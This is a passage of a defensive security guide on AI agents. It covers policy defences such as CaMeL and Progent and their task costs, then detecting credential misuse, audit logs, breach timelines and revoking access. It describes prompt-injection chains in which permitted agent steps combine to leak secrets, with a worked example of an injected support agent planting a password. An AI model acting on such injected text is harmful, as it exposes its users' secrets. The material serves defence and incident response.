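The perfect security score depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it has to work out which fields outsiders can write to. Narisetty and colleagues add that the version of FIDES available to developers treats unlabeled data as trusted.

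### Work that the policies block

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which do, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page that customers must log in first.

| Tasks completed, no attack | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
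|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in this test but completed no tasks, so the result doesn't show that it can protect a useful agent. It fixed its program before it could learn what the task required. Progent can change its rules, but with more than 30 tools to choose from, it had trouble setting the right ones, and by the later steps it had often blocked nearly everything useful.

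Li and colleagues chose these tasks to expose the weakness, and most of a company's requests will be more predictable. Newer models may also do better. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) offers a partial remedy for agents that operate a computer screen, which is to plan many branches in advance. It reports that agents built this way completed 65 to 68 per cent of 60 tasks when they had five attempts at each. But more branches also give an attacker more to choose from.

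Ma and colleagues' results are a strong argument for keeping the policy on during open-ended requests. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 87.5 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Open-ended requests, which policies handle worst, are therefore also the most dangerous to run without one. A company can give predictable jobs to agents with strict policies and have a person supervise the open-ended ones.

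### Permitted steps that combine into a leak

A policy that checks each step separately can allow every step of an attack. In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security reported this problem in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that run in automated workflows, where nobody reviews each step. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the general pattern. An outsider submits text to a public code repository, and the agent reads it. The agent then runs a command that the software has approved because it only reads data. Another part of the workflow posts the result publicly, as it does with all results.

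Meged tested the companies' own repositories with the settings they provide or recommend. Anthropic's workflow revealed secrets. Google's software did not enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory gave this the highest possible severity score. In OpenAI's workflow, a later stage trusted information that an earlier stage had written. Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported, but Meged kept finding another route through the same workflow.

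Labels like those FIDES uses are a good solution in principle. If the command's output kept the label of the secret it contained, a check before posting would block the post. But the label has to survive every handover between programs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' example of job applicants shows how easily it can be lost. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in current systems for authorising agents.

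Until software does this reliably, someone has to trace the handovers manually. Help Net Security quotes Meged's advice to follow everything the agent produces to the next program that uses it, and to ask what that program is allowed to do. Suppose the support agent is allowed to write notes on customer records, and a separate program emails customers a copy of their record every Sunday. An injected agent could put Ann's password in a note on the attacker's record without breaking any rule, and the other program would email it to the attacker. The company could prevent this by leaving the agent's notes out of the Sunday email.

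## Detecting misuse and revoking access

Narrow credentials and rules on tool calls won't stop every attack, so a company also has to detect misuse and revoke the agent's access. Misuse is hard to detect because the service receives a valid credential from an approved application, and the calls may resemble the agent's normal work. For example, an email assistant normally reads a lot of mail, so a thief using its token to do the same may not stand out.

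The security company Red Canary describes an investigation of a grant that let ChatGPT read a user's mail. The grant turned out to be harmless, but investigating it took much the same steps as investigating a real attack. An alert on every application with permission to read mail would therefore go off constantly in a company that uses AI assistants.

### Signals of misuse

An administrator can set a fairly reliable alert on permissions that the agent holds but has no tool to use. The support agent's original OAuth grant allowed it to send mail, but it had no tool for sending. If a message goes out under that grant, somebody is probably using the credential outside the agent. The company can set an alert on every operation in the authority footprint A(F) but not in T, the set of operations the tools can carry out. False alarms should be rare unless another program shares the credential. This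 alert won't catch an injected agent, which can only use its tools. It also doesn't work for an agent that can run code, because T then covers the whole footprint.

Connections from unfamiliar network addresses can also reveal a thief. Salesloft told customers in its *Trust Center* that Drift's traffic should come only from a published list of addresses, and that they should investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues listed 20 addresses linked to the attack, 18 of them exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The thief who entered Cloudflare's account used only the other two, which belonged to the hosting companies Amazon and DigitalOcean. An alert for Tor would have missed that theft, but a check against Drift's published addresses would have flagged the first login. Neither check would detect an injected agent, because it calls from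 its usual address.

Unusual queries can give earlier warning than a bulk export. The attacker who stole Cloudflare's support cases listed the record types in its Salesforce account about four and a half days before exporting the cases. A chat agent has little need to list record types or check Salesforce's request limits.

Searches for secrets are a less dependable signal. Salesloft published one of the thieves' queries, which it says looked for known secret patterns in support cases. But Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves also searched the data after taking it, when the victims' logs could no longer record the searches.

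To catch an injected agent, the company has to compare the agent's API calls with its task. The support agent should only look up customers who have just emailed, so a lookup with no matching email should trigger an alert. No rule this simple works for a general assistant. The company can watch for a sudden rise in the number of files the assistant reads, but an attacker who takes a few files a day could stay below the threshold.

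### What the audit logs record

| Log | Useful details | Worth knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace OAuth log | Application, API method, network address, scopes, size of the response | Only some editions record individual API calls |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | API requests, with the application's identifier | An administrator must turn it on and choose where to store it |
| Salesforce Event Monitoring | Activity of the connection's user, and the queries it ran | The Drift thieves deleted their export jobs, but the logs survived |
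| GitHub audit log | The token used, its scopes and the name of the calling program | The caller chooses the program name and can fake it |

Google's *OAuth log events* lists Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus among the editions that record API calls. In other editions, an administrator can see that an employee authorised an application but not what the application did afterwards. Response size helps administrators spot bulk copying, since reading a thousand messages returns far more data than changing a label.

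Microsoft requires an Azure subscription for the Graph activity log. A company that turns the log on after an attack will have no record of the attacker's earlier requests.

Logs also have to go back far enough to cover the start of an intrusion. Salesloft dates the intrusion from 22 March 2025, 151 days before it detected the problem, so a company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the earliest records.

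### Telling the agent's actions from its user's

Logs can usually distinguish an agent's actions from its user's if the agent has its own identity. Microsoft describes an `agentType` field in Entra ID's audit logs and an "Is Agent" filter for sign-ins. In an FAQ that seems to be older, Microsoft warns that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. It adds that the Graph activity log records an agent's requests as if they came from an ordinary application, so an investigator has to match them with the sign-in log.

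An administrator should check which of these descriptions fits the company's logs. The company's alerts also need updating, because existing rules don't recognise the new values, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*. An agent connected as an ordinary application should appear as `notAgentic`, so the filter will miss it.

When an agent acts with a user's delegated permissions, the application's identifier may be the only sign that the agent, not the user, acted. Google's log records that identifier, which distinguishes the agent's API calls from the employee's own work in a browser. Google has also added a field for actions performed with an AI agent, but so far the field identifies the agent's product only for flows in Google Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automations. Graeber's Red Canary series on investigating events from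 agents that use Microsoft's Entra Agent ID also covers agents acting with delegated permissions.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes how GitHub marks its Copilot agent's actions and records the session and who started it. Another vendor's agent that uses an employee's personal access token will appear under the employee's name. But *Audit log events for your organization* lists log fields that identify the token, so an investigator can still recognise the agent if nothing else uses that token.

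Even a log that correctly names the agent doesn't show whether its user or a planted email prompted the action. An investigator needs the text the agent read to determine that. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), some enterprises can now send Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to their security software. The company has to protect these records as carefully as the original data, because they may contain passwords the agent came across.

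### How long detection took in three breaches

The Drift, Context.ai and Composio breaches show how long it can take the people affected to learn of a theft. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the Drift theft on the same day as Cloudflare.

| | Drift, 2025 | Context.ai, 2026 | Composio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse began | 8 August | Not published | 21 May, about 01:05 Pacific time |
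| Supplier noticed | 20 August | Intrusion: March. Stolen tokens: 19 April | 21 May |
| Tokens revoked | Salesforce: 20 August. Email: 28 August | Not published | Known leaks: "immediately". Many others: by 24 May |
| Customers learned | Cloudflare and Workday: 23 August | One in March, others from 19 April | From 21 May |

The start of the Composio breach is uncertain. The table uses the period for which Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity, but Hyperagent gives a possible start about two hours earlier.

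Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it detected the problem, but the thief had finished copying Cloudflare's data three days earlier. Cloudflare then had to search the stolen text, and it notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. During that time, any customer who had pasted a password for another service into a support case had no warning from Cloudflare.

In all three breaches, the supplier at first underestimated how many users were affected. Salesloft overlooked the email tokens, which thieves had used on 9 August. In March, Context.ai told only one customer about its intrusion, and it recognised the token theft only after Vercel gave it information, according to its *Security Incident Response Statement*. Composio first indicated that Hatz AI was unaffected, then advised all its users to replace their keys and reset their connected accounts.

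As soon as a company hears that a supplier has been breached, it should revoke every credential the supplier held, even if the supplier says only some were exposed. It should also search its own logs without waiting for a notice. Elastic received no notice about the Drift theft, but it looked anyway and found an exposed email account.

### Revoking access in order

If an administrator suspects that someone has misused the support agent or its credentials, the steps are:

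1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled runs, and save its logs. This stops an injected agent but not a thief with a copy of its token.
2. Revoke each OAuth token at the service that issued it, such as Google or Salesforce.
3. Rotate the agent's API keys, which means replacing each key and deleting the old one. If a thief may have a key, delete it first and accept that some programs will stop working.
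4. Rotate every secret the agent could read, including passwords in mail, files and support tickets.
5. Look for anything the attacker left behind, such as new OAuth grants, keys, mail-forwarding rules, automated workflows or accounts like the guest user at Salesloft.
6. Reconnect the agent with less access.

The administrator has to revoke the tokens before resetting passwords because a thief who can still read the mailbox can use emailed reset links, much as Composio's attacker used sign-in links. If the fifth step reveals a grant that still works, the administrator should revoke it and repeat the fourth step, since the thief may have read the new passwords too.

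The secrets stored in an account still need to be rotated when the account is deleted. Vercel told customers to replace their exposed secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen database password keeps working after the project is gone.

Cloudflare disconnected Drift and every other third-party integration from Salesforce, then restored them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls. It also began replacing those secrets weekly. That is a lot of work to do by hand, but a small company can at least replace the secrets of every integration connected to the affected service.

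### When revocation doesn't work

Composio had to revoke credentials across about 100 types of connection, and its record shows several ways in which this can fail.

Deleting a connection in Composio may leave the token valid at the service that issued it. Composio has a separate revocation request, which it forwards to the service. Hyperagent similarly warns that the "disconnect" option on its own page removes the credential from Hyperagent but not the permission at the provider. An employee who clicks it may wrongly think that access has been revoked.

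Composio could revoke API keys itself at only a few services, including Vercel and Cloudflare. For most others, the key's owner had to sign in to the service and delete the key. Mintlify could report only that it had "attempted" to revoke all its customers' credentials. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens for Drift by changing its own client keys, but customers had to revoke their API keys one service at a time.

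Google refuses to revoke some tokens for applications that a Workspace administrator has approved, even though the tokens still work. The administrator has to remove the application in the Admin console instead. Google can also refuse after someone deletes or disables the OAuth client, which is the application's registration with Google. An administrator who owns the registration should therefore revoke its tokens before deleting it.

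A Microsoft refresh token lasts 90 days by default in most applications, and the application receives a new one each time it uses the old one. Microsoft does not revoke the old token when it issues the new one, so a stolen copy can keep working after the agent has switched to a newer token. Even after an administrator revokes the refresh tokens, an access token usually works until it expires, which Microsoft puts at one hour by default. Some applications support continuous access evaluation, which can reduce that delay to almost zero.

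### Whether a password reset ends access

Whether an OAuth token survives a password reset depends on the service, the token's scopes and how someone resets the password. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a column that promotes Material Security's products, is too broad in stating that OAuth tokens survive password resets.

| Action | Does the agent's refresh token still work? |
|---|---|
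| Google: password change, grant includes mail | No |
| Google: password change, grant covers only the calendar | Yes |
| Microsoft: user changes or resets their own password | Yes |
| Microsoft: administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Yes |
| Microsoft: administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | No |
| Microsoft: administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | No |

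The Microsoft rows apply to confidential clients, which are applications that can keep their own secret, usually because they run on a server. Most hosted agents are confidential clients. An agent with app-only access doesn't depend on any user's password, so a password reset doesn't affect it.

Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, which keep their access after a password change even if they read mail. According to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a grant for calendar access alone also survives, and an administrator should assume the same of a grant for files alone. Changing the password is still worthwhile if a thief may know the old one, but the administrator must also revoke the agent's grant.

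### A revocation drill

A company can find out how quickly it can do all this by revoking one agent's access on a quiet morning. For the support agent, the drill could run as follows:

1. Give an administrator the agent's name, start a clock, and note when they have found all its credentials in the inventory.
2. Have a test program make one harmless request a minute with each old credential.
3. Revoke the credentials, and note when each service starts to refuse the requests.
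4. Record what else stops working, such as a forgotten script that used the same database key.
5. Reconnect the agent with new credentials, and note when it is sorting mail again.

If the administrator needs 40 minutes to find the credentials and 20 to revoke them, a thief making one lookup a second could copy 3,600 customer records in that time. A mail token might work for another hour if the service lets existing access tokens expire instead of cancelling them. The company could save much of the 40 minutes by including a link to each service's revocation page in the inventory.

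According to Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, an attacker used an automated GitHub account in May 2026 to copy code from the company, which makes monitoring software. The copying began 52 hours before Grafana Labs confirmed the attack. Within 1 hour 54 minutes of confirming it, the company had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew were affected, and within about three and a half hours it had suspended all its GitHub applications.

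The drill should therefore test detection too. A few days before the revocation, a colleague can use the agent's database key from an unfamiliar IP address to count all the customer records, without telling whoever monitors the logs. The detection time is how long it takes for somebody to ask about that query.
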